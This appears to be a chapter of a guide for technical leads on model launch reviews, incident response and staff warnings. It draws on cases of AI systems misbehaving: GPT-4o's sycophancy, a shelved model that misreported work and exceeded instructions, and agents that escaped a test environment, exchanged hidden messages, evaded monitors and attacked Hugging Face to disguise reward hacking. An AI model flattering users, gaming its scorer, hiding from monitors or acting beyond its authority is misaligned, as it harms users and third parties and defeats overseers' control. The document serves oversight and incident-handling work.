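Yet OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers were studying related behaviour, such as users' emotional reliance on the model. The company's Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, but the launch process included no tests for sycophancy or the related behaviour.

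OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to hold back a model with good scores because a few experts had a bad feeling about it. OpenAI launched the model because of the positive signals from users, and now calls that the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see that the model wasn't behaving as expected. They changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Restoring the old model doesn't undo decisions that the new one endorsed. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) includes a user report in which ChatGPT endorsed a person's decision to stop taking medication.

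### What employees told the New York Times

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously.

Engineers had made many candidates for the April update. In the A/B test, users preferred the winning version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it every day, according to four employees. By then, the share of people who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for the ChatGPT product team.

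The Model Behavior team, which looked after ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement that sycophancy wasn't explicitly flagged in hands-on testing. The accounts could both be accurate if people named the problem in the channel but nobody entered it in the test results. If so, the people deciding whether to launch may have read that the model was "slightly off" when their colleagues had already identified the problem as sycophancy.

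The rollback was also less complete than it sounded. OpenAI restored GG, a version from late March, because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. But Sam Altman had publicly described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Before a launch, the lead should check that the fallback doesn't have the fault she is worried about.

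Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. HH was in use for only a few days, so the count doesn't measure the harm from this launch decision, but it does show why a fault that sounds like bad manners was worth testing for.

### A measured benefit and an unmeasured doubt

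Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a post on his software blog, concluded that OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers' vibe checks. He is right about this launch, but always trusting the testers would be a poor rule. Experienced people often dislike a change only because they are used to the old version, and a company that stopped every time somebody felt uneasy would release very little.

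A bigger problem was that the A/B test gave less independent evidence than it seemed to. OpenAI had used thumbs-up ratings both to train the model and to judge models in A/B tests, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well. The return rate had a similar weakness, since flattery is one reason users come back. For each figure in a launch review, the lead should ask whether engineers also trained the model on it, and whether the suspected fault could improve it. If either answer is yes, a good result isn't evidence that the model lacks the fault.

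She should then try to turn the doubt into a measurement. For example, testers could write 50 conversations in which the user is plainly wrong or proposes something unwise, and run them on both versions. Graders who don't know which version produced each answer could count how often the model agrees. If the old version agrees in 10 conversations and the new one in 25, reviewers can weigh that increase against the A/B result. The work might take two days. The general method was available in April 2025, since Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022.

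Research findings also need a route into the launch review. Suppose a researcher at the invented health company finds that the chatbot tends to agree with patients who play down their symptoms. She presents this at a seminar, but the launch tests don't change because nobody is responsible for adding one. To prevent this, the research leads could give the release assessor a list every three months of worrying behaviours that no launch test covers. For each item, the assessor would either assign someone to build a test or record why the company can do without one. The launch report should list the untested items next to the scores. If nobody can name a research finding that changed a launch test in the past year, findings probably aren't reaching the launch review.

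### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It planned to let some users try certain models early, and said it would announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

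Three months later, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI hadn't published technical details of its fixes or arranged an independent check of them. It also listed open questions, including who had authorised the April launch and what score a model needed to pass.

In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which flattered users less. Stanford psychiatrists working with Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. But in October, the head of ChatGPT told all staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. His message linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. That target brings back the pressure that helped HH win, although it doesn't break any of the promises.

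The promise about small updates has held up better. In October 2026, OpenAI published a separate safety report for an incremental update. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has sections on mental health, made-up facts and deceiving users. But publishing test results doesn't establish that OpenAI would have held back the update if the results had been bad.

### How much a clean test result proves

The red team needed about 300 clean conversations to show that a failure rate was below 1%, and the same calculation works for any number of tests. If a model fails in a share *p* of conversations, the chance that testers see no failure in *n* independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

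(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The table applies the rule to an imaginary service with 10 million conversations a day.

| Tests without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |

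The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but 3,000 clean tests alone cannot rule out 10,000 failures a day. Lowering the upper limit to one failure a day would take 30 million clean tests, which is one reason companies also need monitoring after release. If testers see a single failure, the limit rises to about 4.7 divided by the number of tests, so a manager who dismisses one failure as a fluke discards more information than he may think.

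OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a clean result in a test of whether a model would go beyond its authorised target when a task was difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. That is a large improvement at almost any sample size. How much risk could remain depends on the number of attempts, because the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate would be about 3% after 100 attempts but 0.03% after 10,000.

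The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. If testers write 100 situations and rephrase each 30 times, they have 3,000 conversations but perhaps only about 100 independent tests, so the limit is back near 3%. The rule also applies only to the kind of failure the graders were looking for. In April 2025, OpenAI could have run millions of tests for malicious use without learning whether its model flattered users.

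### When a delay is worth its cost

The comparison that justified a $100,000 delay for a one-in-five risk of a $2 million fault also works as a general rule for launch reviews. If waiting would let the company find and repair the fault, delay makes sense when:

probability that the warning is right × harm if it is right > cost of delay

Suppose launching would do 50 units of harm if the warning is right, and delaying would do 4 units either way. Waiting is worthwhile if the chance that the warning is right exceeds 4/50, or 8%.

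| | Harm of 20 | Harm of 50 | Harm of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay costs 2 | 10% | 4% | 1% |
| Delay costs 4 | 20% | 8% | 2% |
| Delay costs 10 | 50% | 20% | 5% |

If the delay has only a 50% chance of leading to a repair, each of these thresholds doubles. A quick check lowers the threshold. Suppose two days of testing cost 1 and would reliably show whether the warning is right, and the company takes the full delay only if it is. The check is then worthwhile whenever the probability that the warning is right exceeds 1/(50 − 4), or about 2%.

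People dispute the probability and the harm, often for good reasons. A tester who has spent a week with the model may put the probability at 50%, while a product manager who has seen three such warnings come to nothing says 5%. Test results don't always settle the dispute. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that models may behave differently when they notice a test, which can make them look better or worse than they are. In one study, models prone to reasoning about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what many people would expect. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests were more useful for comparing two models than for estimating how often either would fail.

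Ordinary mistakes add to the uncertainty. On 22 September 2026, 19 days after GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI (2026) revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a set of health evaluations, because it had configured the earlier tests wrongly.

Harm is even harder to estimate than the cost of delay. The company bears that cost, while users suffer most of the harm. The product team tends to estimate the cost of delay and the safety team the harm, because those are what they care about, and each has a reason to estimate high.

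The formula is therefore most useful for finding out whether a disagreement matters. Before the meeting, each reviewer writes down a probability without seeing the others'. If the threshold is 8% and the answers are 10%, 15% and 30%, all three support waiting, so the reviewers needn't agree on which is right. If two reviewers answer 3% and 30%, the lead should ask what evidence would bring their estimates closer together and try to get it before the launch date.

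Delaying the GPT-4o update would probably have had only modest downsides, because users already had a working version. Outsiders don't know whether anyone at OpenAI estimated them.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI again had a model that was better in some ways and worse in others, and this time it decided against a release. GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less often on hard tasks, which Saachi Jain described as progress on "model laziness", but it did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. It misreported its work, exceeded its instructions and tried to use external tools when that could create risks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*.

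On Monday 28 September, the day before OpenAI's developer conference, the Wall Street Journal broke the news that OpenAI had shelved its newest model, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Explaining the decision, Jain said, "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

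Much of what a technical lead would want to know isn't public. The Journal didn't name the two evaluations, as The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* points out. The coverage also doesn't give the scores or the pass mark, or say who made the final decision or whether anyone argued for launching.

The decision kept OpenAI's 2025 promise to let a model's own behaviour block a release, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI had learned from GPT-4o. Test scores supported the doubts about GPT-6.1 Astra, whereas the doubts about HH were mostly impressions. OpenAI had also just been through the Hugging Face attack, which made a model that exceeds its authority look much more dangerous. A better test of the promise would be whether OpenAI stops a launch because experts feel uneasy about a model with good scores.

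Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave the company credit but objected that a private company shouldn't make the decision. So little has been published that outsiders can't judge whether another company would have made the same decision based on the same results.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after holding back GPT-6.1, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Poor reporting was also one of the reasons for shelving GPT-6.1. Without GPT-6.1's scores, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the company largely repaired the fault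 or accepted a similar one, which makes its standard for launching a model harder to work out.

GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was in a test. thezvi argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the tests become less reliable as models improve. At the least, a result that only matches the previous model's should count for less if the new model is better at spotting tests.

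### Options between yes and no

A company rarely has to choose between releasing everything to everyone and releasing nothing. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra in August 2026 while still planning to release it. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra first to a limited set of organisations and then, over the following days, to paying ChatGPT users. At first, only a group of testers had access to the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities. A company can also hold back one model without holding back related ones. On 26 October, OpenAI published *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report for another GPT-6.1 model, GPT-6.1 Terra.

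| Option | When it helps | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Delay for one named test | The doubt is specific enough to test within days | Nobody has agreed which result would stop the launch |
| Leave out one feature | The harm depends on that feature | Users get the same bad answer another way |
| Trial for volunteers | Users can recognise the fault | Volunteers like new products more than other people do |
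| Staged release | The fault appears quickly and engineers can reverse the release | The next stage starts on a fixed date, whatever the results |
| Access for approved users only | The danger is deliberate misuse | The fault harms the approved users themselves |

Limiting access to approved users works for cyber risks, because the company can check who is applying. It would have done little about GPT-4o's flattery, which affected people using the model normally. A trial with volunteers might not have caught the problem either, since the people in the A/B test liked the model.

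A staged release is often the best compromise, but each stage has to be large enough and long enough for the fault to appear. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 conversations, a first stage of 1,000 conversations has about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of containing none. With 3,000 conversations, the chance falls to about 5%. OpenAI released the April update to everyone within two days, and staff recognised its problems two days later. If OpenAI had limited the update to a small share of users for a week, and someone had been looking for the right problem, most people would never have seen the update.

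Somebody also has to find the bad answers among the good ones. A nurse who reads 200 randomly chosen conversations out of 3,000 will probably miss all three dangerous answers. At the health company, she should instead read every conversation that mentions breathing. The plan for each stage should name the person who watches the results and the finding that would end the stage, such as a single answer that tells a patient with severe breathing trouble to wait. It should also name the fallback version, which the team has already tested for the suspected fault. The next stage should begin only when the release assessor confirms in writing that she has seen the results.

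### Recording a dissent

If the company launches despite a reviewer's objection, the record should contain the objection in the reviewer's own words. A summary such as "concerns about tone discussed" will be useless a month later. The reviewer should write it before the decision, since afterwards she may soften it to keep the peace or sharpen it because she is annoyed.

A useful dissent includes a prediction that can turn out wrong. The release assessor at the health company might write: "I think there's a 30% chance that this version reassures patients with severe breathing trouble more often than the current one does. If it does, nurses should find at least one case in the first 3,000 conversations." A tester who can't be this specific should still be able to write that the model feels wrong, attach the three conversations that bothered her most and suggest a test.

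The person who approves the launch then writes a reply below the dissent. The medical director might reply that she puts the chance at 5%, has limited the first stage to patients whose answers a nurse reads, and will reopen the decision if the nurses find a single case. She also sets a date for her and the assessor to compare the prediction with the results. If the 3,000 conversations contain no such answer, the assessor has learned something about her own judgement, but she should be just as willing to write the next dissent.

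## Responding to incidents and changing the organisation afterwards

Some failures happen without anyone predicting them, and others happen before there is a launch to review. An incident is an event in which a model has done harm, or nearly done harm, and that needs a response before the next scheduled meeting.

In this example, the health company has mistakenly connected a training environment to the hospitals' real booking system. At ten past nine on a Tuesday, a hospital receptionist phones because patients have arrived for appointments that no longer exist. The table covers the incident from her call onwards.

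| Step | At the health company | Finished when | How it usually goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | The receptionist's call reaches the engineer on duty | Someone has declared an incident | The call reaches a salesperson, who logs a complaint |
| Name one person in charge | The technical lead takes over | Everyone involved knows her name | Two managers give different orders |
| Contain | She pauses the run, cuts the connection and saves the logs | A second engineer has tried the connection and failed | Somebody restarts the system and erases the evidence |
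| Tell those affected | She phones every hospital before noon | Each hospital confirms that it knows | The company waits until it understands the cause |
| Find causes | Someone from outside the training team leads a review | The review explains why nobody noticed, as well as what happened | It stops at the engineer who typed the wrong address |
| Assign corrections | Each correction gets one owner and a date | The owner has given up other work to do it | "The team" owns it |
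| Check the corrections | The release assessor tries to repeat the failure | She fails, and tells the hospitals so | The owner marks her own work as done |

The person in charge of an incident shouldn't repair anything herself. If she is reading logs, she can't also decide whether to phone the hospitals, and she will probably keep reading logs. A rota should name her before an incident happens, and she needs the authority to pause a training run without asking the people who own it. One colleague writes down each decision and its time. Another answers the chief executive's questions, which can otherwise take up her whole morning.

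The first call to a hospital can be short. It covers what happened, which bookings may be wrong, what the hospital should do now, and when to expect the next update.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's agents escaped its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The company's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes what OpenAI staff saw in the weeks beforehand.

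| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders of the July response didn't know about the messages or grasp their significance |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation | On-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop |
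| 4–5 July | A shared internal server failed, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | They took it offline and made repairs; cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems | Nobody noticed |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
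| 19–20 July | Another alarm led investigators to the agents | OpenAI stopped the evaluation and told Hugging Face |

OpenAI missed some of these signs and failed to act on others, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The July repair is the most useful case for a technical lead to study, because the responders did a lot right. They saved the server's storage, cancelled the agents' passwords and reported the flaw to the software's maker. But they treated the incident only as a server fault, although the agents were also behaving in a way nobody had intended. By 8 July, a day after the evaluations resumed, the agents had a new way of exchanging messages. Before a restart, somebody should have to show that the behaviour has stopped, not just that the server has been repaired.

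Different people did different kinds of monitoring. Security staff monitored the network. OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, which covered many training runs and most of the company's internal coding work, but not this evaluation. OpenAI estimates in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be optimistic, since OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour. An alert also helps only if the person who receives it stops the run, and on 27 June the people who received one didn't. OpenAI's later 30-minute rule addresses that problem more directly than better monitors do.

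The enquiry of 17 July also suggests that whenever a company discloses an attack by an unidentified intruder, a lead whose models can hack should check her own logs for the dates of the attack on the day of the disclosure.

### Anthropic and its outside testers

Anthropic checked its own records after OpenAI's disclosure. By its own account, it began reading transcripts of past evaluations on 23 July, stopped all cyber evaluations that day, and found the next day that Claude models had got into the systems of three real organisations during tests with Irregular, an outside contractor. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that a third-party test environment had internet access by mistake, while Claude's instructions said it had no access. In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real website.

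The contractor had to keep the environment closed, and Anthropic supplied a model without its usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but usually only reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards.

Suppose three of a company's transcripts contain a breach, and the company reads a random 5% of all its transcripts. The chance that it misses all three is 0.95³, or about 86%. To cut that chance to 10%, it would have to read about 54% of its transcripts, which in practice means having software read every one.

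The earliest breach happened in April and went undetected for about three months. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote in a follow-up letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the breaches. This is a critic's reading, but the dates support it, since Anthropic started looking two days after a competitor's disclosure. The two affected organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything either.

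Anthropic now asks outside testers who use its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of rules. The test environment has no internet access by default, and someone verifies this before every evaluation. Testers confirm that each task can be solved, because agents given an impossible task tend to look for other ways to finish it. They state the model's limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, since a false claim can lead a model to doubt that the systems it encounters are real. A monitor ends any run that exceeds these limits.

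Closing the network would not have prevented every case. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during tests in which the institute had deliberately given it access. In tests like that, teams have to rely on the written limits and the monitor.

Meta and Google have had cases involving Irregular too. When one contractor tests models for several developers, a mistake in its environment can affect all of them. Each developer's contract should therefore require the contractor to report such a mistake to every customer the day it learns of it. The contract should also name the person who checks the network before a run, the person who watches it, and whom each should call at night.

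### How long it took to tell people

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it linked its own agents to the break-in and published a first account the next day (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic found its breaches on a Friday and told Irregular and the affected organisations on the Monday. A delay of that length matters if a contractor's other customers are still using the same settings.

The slowest known warning concerned a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's agents gained access on 18 June, OpenAI became aware of it in August, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days after the access. Better monitoring would have helped OpenAI find out sooner, but it would not have shortened the delay between OpenAI finding out and the government learning of it, which lasted 10 to 40 days depending on when in August OpenAI found out. Shortening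 that delay requires a person whose job is to tell the outside organisation, and a deadline that starts when someone first has good reason to suspect a breach, even if the investigation is unfinished.

*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. With a list that long, the lead should contact hospitals and government services first, even if a technology company would be easier to reach. Long delays in notification can also result from a more thorough search, because a company that reviews its old logs will find old incidents, whereas a company that never looks will have no delays to report.

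### Looking for causes before blame

In the Hugging Face attack, a responder advised against stopping the run on 27 June, but another responder might well have given the same advice. The run was a hacking test, so signs of hacking may have looked normal, and OpenAI only began afterwards to define which kinds of model behaviour staff must escalate. If the company had only disciplined that person, the next responder to face such an alarm would still have lacked guidance.

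In what software companies call a blameless review, the reviewers ask what each person knew at the time and why the decision seemed sensible, and they usually write down roles instead of names. The main argument for this is that people hide mistakes they expect to be punished for. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from American pilots, who can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation if they report it promptly.

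Critics reply that if the system is always at fault, nobody is ever accountable. They have a point, because people with authority design the system. Somebody at OpenAI decided which work the reasoning monitors would cover, and somebody let the evaluations restart on 7 July. A review that protects the engineer on call can also protect those decisions from scrutiny. The wording matters too. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in its blog post of the same day it wrote that they "should have", which accepts that someone had a duty to act.

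A company can keep most of the benefit of blameless reviews and still hold people to account. The review protects anyone who made an honest mistake and described it fully. If someone hid evidence or knowingly broke a rule, other people handle the case in a separate process and don't use what that person told the reviewers. For each cause, the reviewers ask who could have changed it before the incident. If the answer is always a junior engineer, they have stopped looking too early. The reviewers shouldn't report to anyone whose decisions they are examining.

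Anthropic had a similar problem with its reviewers in 2026. Automated monitors flagged faulty training environments, but reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use. By that spring, Anthropic was building environments faster than it could check them, and blaming the reviewers would not have changed that. Anthropic is tightening the rules for dismissing a flag, which helps but also gives reviewers more work.

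*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) suggests examining the tools an agent could use, its written reasoning and how its developers trained it. Reviewers can do this only if the company has kept the records. They should also test their explanation where they can. OpenAI noticed that 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation had never been solved by any of its models. Those tasks made up 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their unauthorised messages, which is good evidence that impossible tasks contributed to the incident.

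Anthropic went further and tried to produce the behaviour. It suspected that training had taught its models to cheat, so it trained a model on 80 environments in which models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, that model attacked systems outside its task. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's released models, misbehaved less. Anthropic doesn't claim that cheating was the only cause.

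A company may also misread its agents' motives. OpenAI's technical report describes agents looking online for solutions to their tasks. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so they could make their cheating look legitimate. Hiding the answers better might have been enough if the agents had only wanted the answers, but an agent that wants to deceive its scorer needs different training. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

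### What stopped and what has resumed

Both companies stopped some work over the summer, and most of it has resumed.

| Work | When it stopped | Latest reported state |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: the research model behind most of the attack | By 25 July | Training and use stopped; copies in restricted storage |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | For two weeks, announced on 18 August | Resumed |
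| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Summer | Started on 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | September, for 11 days | Resumed on 1 October |
| Anthropic: its own cyber evaluations | 23 July | Running again by 31 August |
| Anthropic: cyber evaluations by outside testers | 23 July | Resumed by 31 August, under the new rules |
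| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | For several weeks | Most back by 31 August; some waiting for a manual review or a better classifier |

When a company pauses work on a model, it will miss any copies it has forgotten about. OpenAI's staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work with the family of models behind the attack, but six days later they found another checkpoint still in use. The lead should keep a list of every copy of a model and where it is running, because nobody can compile that list quickly during an incident.

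OpenAI's second long pause followed the network mistake of 20 September, which happened even though the company had warned in its August report that human error often opens new security gaps. OpenAI does seem to have reacted faster this time. Counting back 11 days from the restart suggests that the pause began the same day as the mistake, whereas in July the company took a week after the attack ended to discover its own part in the attack.

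Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out. The agents found new flaws and reached the internet, and OpenAI made repairs. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that were harder to exploit.

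Outsiders have checked much less than the number of published reports suggests. Wijk and his two colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and studied about 1,300 transcripts. They took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Greenblatt (2026) lists what the agreement left out, including the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation and its planned corrections. Wijk's report is therefore good evidence of how the agents behaved, but it provides no evidence that the corrections work. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI also hadn't published the exact instructions it gave the agents.

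On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, which they had found during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times.

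In August, Anthropic said it planned to work with METR on an independent review of its incidents. Two METR documents from the autumn cover other subjects, though they could be mistaken for that review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it removed nothing. METR's November report examined how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its research. The Indian Express notes in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that this report is separate from METR's work on the hacking incidents.

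Anthropic's largest reassignment of staff came before the July disclosures, so it wasn't a response to them. In April, the company began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. Around the same time, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems. The exit criteria are worth copying, because without them engineers return to product work as soon as a product manager asks. But the effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside testers, and the first breach happened that same month. A lead planning a similar effort should therefore look for places where her models run that nobody involved in the planning is responsible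 for.

### Telling a correction from a promise

A promised change counts as a correction only if it has an owner, a date, a test and a published or circulated result. "We will improve checks on training environments" has none of these. The health company could instead write that a named engineer will, by 14 March, prevent any training run from starting if it can reach a hospital's network. It could add that the release assessor will then test this by connecting a dummy booking system and trying to start a run, and that the hospitals will get the result by 21 March.

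The verbs in a company's incident report are a quick guide to which changes it has made and which it has only promised. OpenAI removed the shared server from its research environment, which an outsider with access could confirm. It "is developing" a framework for deciding which behaviour staff must escalate, and "will identify" which teams must respond. These may be the most important items in the plan, given what happened on 27 June, but the report gives no date for either. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is further along, since it specifies who must act and when. The company could test it by sending a false alarm at three in the morning and recording how long the run continued.

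Anthropic's checks before release had given no warning of misalignment this serious, so it added a repeatable test. The test gives a model a misconfigured hacking task that it can't solve within the rules, and the model passes if it stops. The result would be stronger evidence if an outside evaluator ran a version that Anthropic's engineers hadn't seen.

The technical lead can keep all the open corrections on one page and read it aloud at the meeting where managers ask for new work. She should look for dates that have moved twice and owners who have changed teams. The team needs to repeat each test after every change to the network and at least every few months, because a training environment closed in March may be open again by June even though nobody decided to open it.

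## Handling disagreement and warnings from staff

Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees emailed senior executives to warn that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures. The New York Times saw the messages, and DT Next carries its report as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newspaper that the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them.

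The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, as its report discloses. Outsiders don't know how many other warnings those executives received or how many came to nothing, and one email among a hundred is harder to pick out at the time than in hindsight. But a lead can notice that an answer about the release date doesn't address whether the monitoring is good enough, even without knowing whether the warning is right.

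### Where warnings get lost

Many warnings get weaker as managers pass them up. At the invented health company, a red teamer writes, "The chatbot told nine of 40 asthma patients to wait. I wouldn't release it." Her manager reports that some asthma answers need work before launch. The head of safety tells the weekly meeting that the red team found problems with urgency advice and that engineers are looking at them. The chief executive hears that safety testing is on track. Nobody lied, but the chief executive doesn't know that the red teamer advised against release.

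If a warning goes through three managers, and each has an 80% chance of passing it on without softening it, about half of warnings arrive unsoftened (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). An easy remedy is to attach the engineer's original sentences to every summary.

Other warnings stop when a manager asks for proof. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that cold would stiffen the rubber rings that sealed the boosters' joints and let hot gas escape, but they couldn't prove it. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice after a private discussion. The officials who gave the final approval hadn't heard about the engineers' advice. A joint failed, the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people on board died.

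Better evidence was available. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster found heat damage on three of the 20 earlier flights with seals at 66°F (19°C) or warmer, and on all four colder flights. The people arguing that night had compared only the flights with damage, which hid the pattern. Before rejecting a badly argued warning, a lead should therefore give its author a day and the help of a colleague who is good with data. She should also make sure that the people who want to launch the model have to show it is safe enough, instead of asking objectors to prove that it will hurt someone.

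Warnings also disappear when a company breaks up the team handling them, or when they sit in an official inbox. In September 2026, researchers at the Objective-See Foundation, a security nonprofit, reported a flaw that could expose a ChatGPT user's private conversations. According to DT Next, their report stalled in OpenAI's official reporting programme until one of them contacted friends at the company and its chief information security officer, who responded. OpenAI fixed the flaw, but the official route had failed, because someone without those contacts would still have been waiting. A lead can test her company's route by sending a harmless practice warning and counting the days until someone with authority answers.

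### How exceptions come to seem safe

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced NASA's decision to launch Challenger to how engineers had handled earlier damage to the booster's seals. The design didn't allow for hot gas damaging the seals, but engineers found such damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They analysed it, decided there was enough margin and accepted it. When worse damage appeared later, they compared it with what they had already accepted. Vaughan rejected the popular explanation that managers had knowingly broken the rules to keep to a schedule.

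In what Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance, people accept a departure from a rule, nothing terrible happens, and the departure becomes the standard for judging the next one. It is hard to spot because each decision can follow the proper procedure. Her book reconstructs one disaster in detail, so it can't show how often accepted exceptions end in harm.

In model testing, for example, the health company might require its chatbot to pass all 300 emergency conversations before a release.

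| Release | Failures in 300 | Reason for accepting them | Harm reported afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 1 | "The graders disagreed about this one" | None |
| June | 3 | "Close to the March result" | None |
| September | 7 | "Same kind of failure as in June" | None |
| December | 12 | "Within the usual range" | None |

By December, the chatbot is failing 4% of emergencies, which nobody would have approved in March. The clean record is also weak evidence of safety. If each of these releases had a 10% chance of causing serious harm, the chance that all four would cause none would still be about 66% (0.9⁴). A patient who waited too long may also never tell the company.

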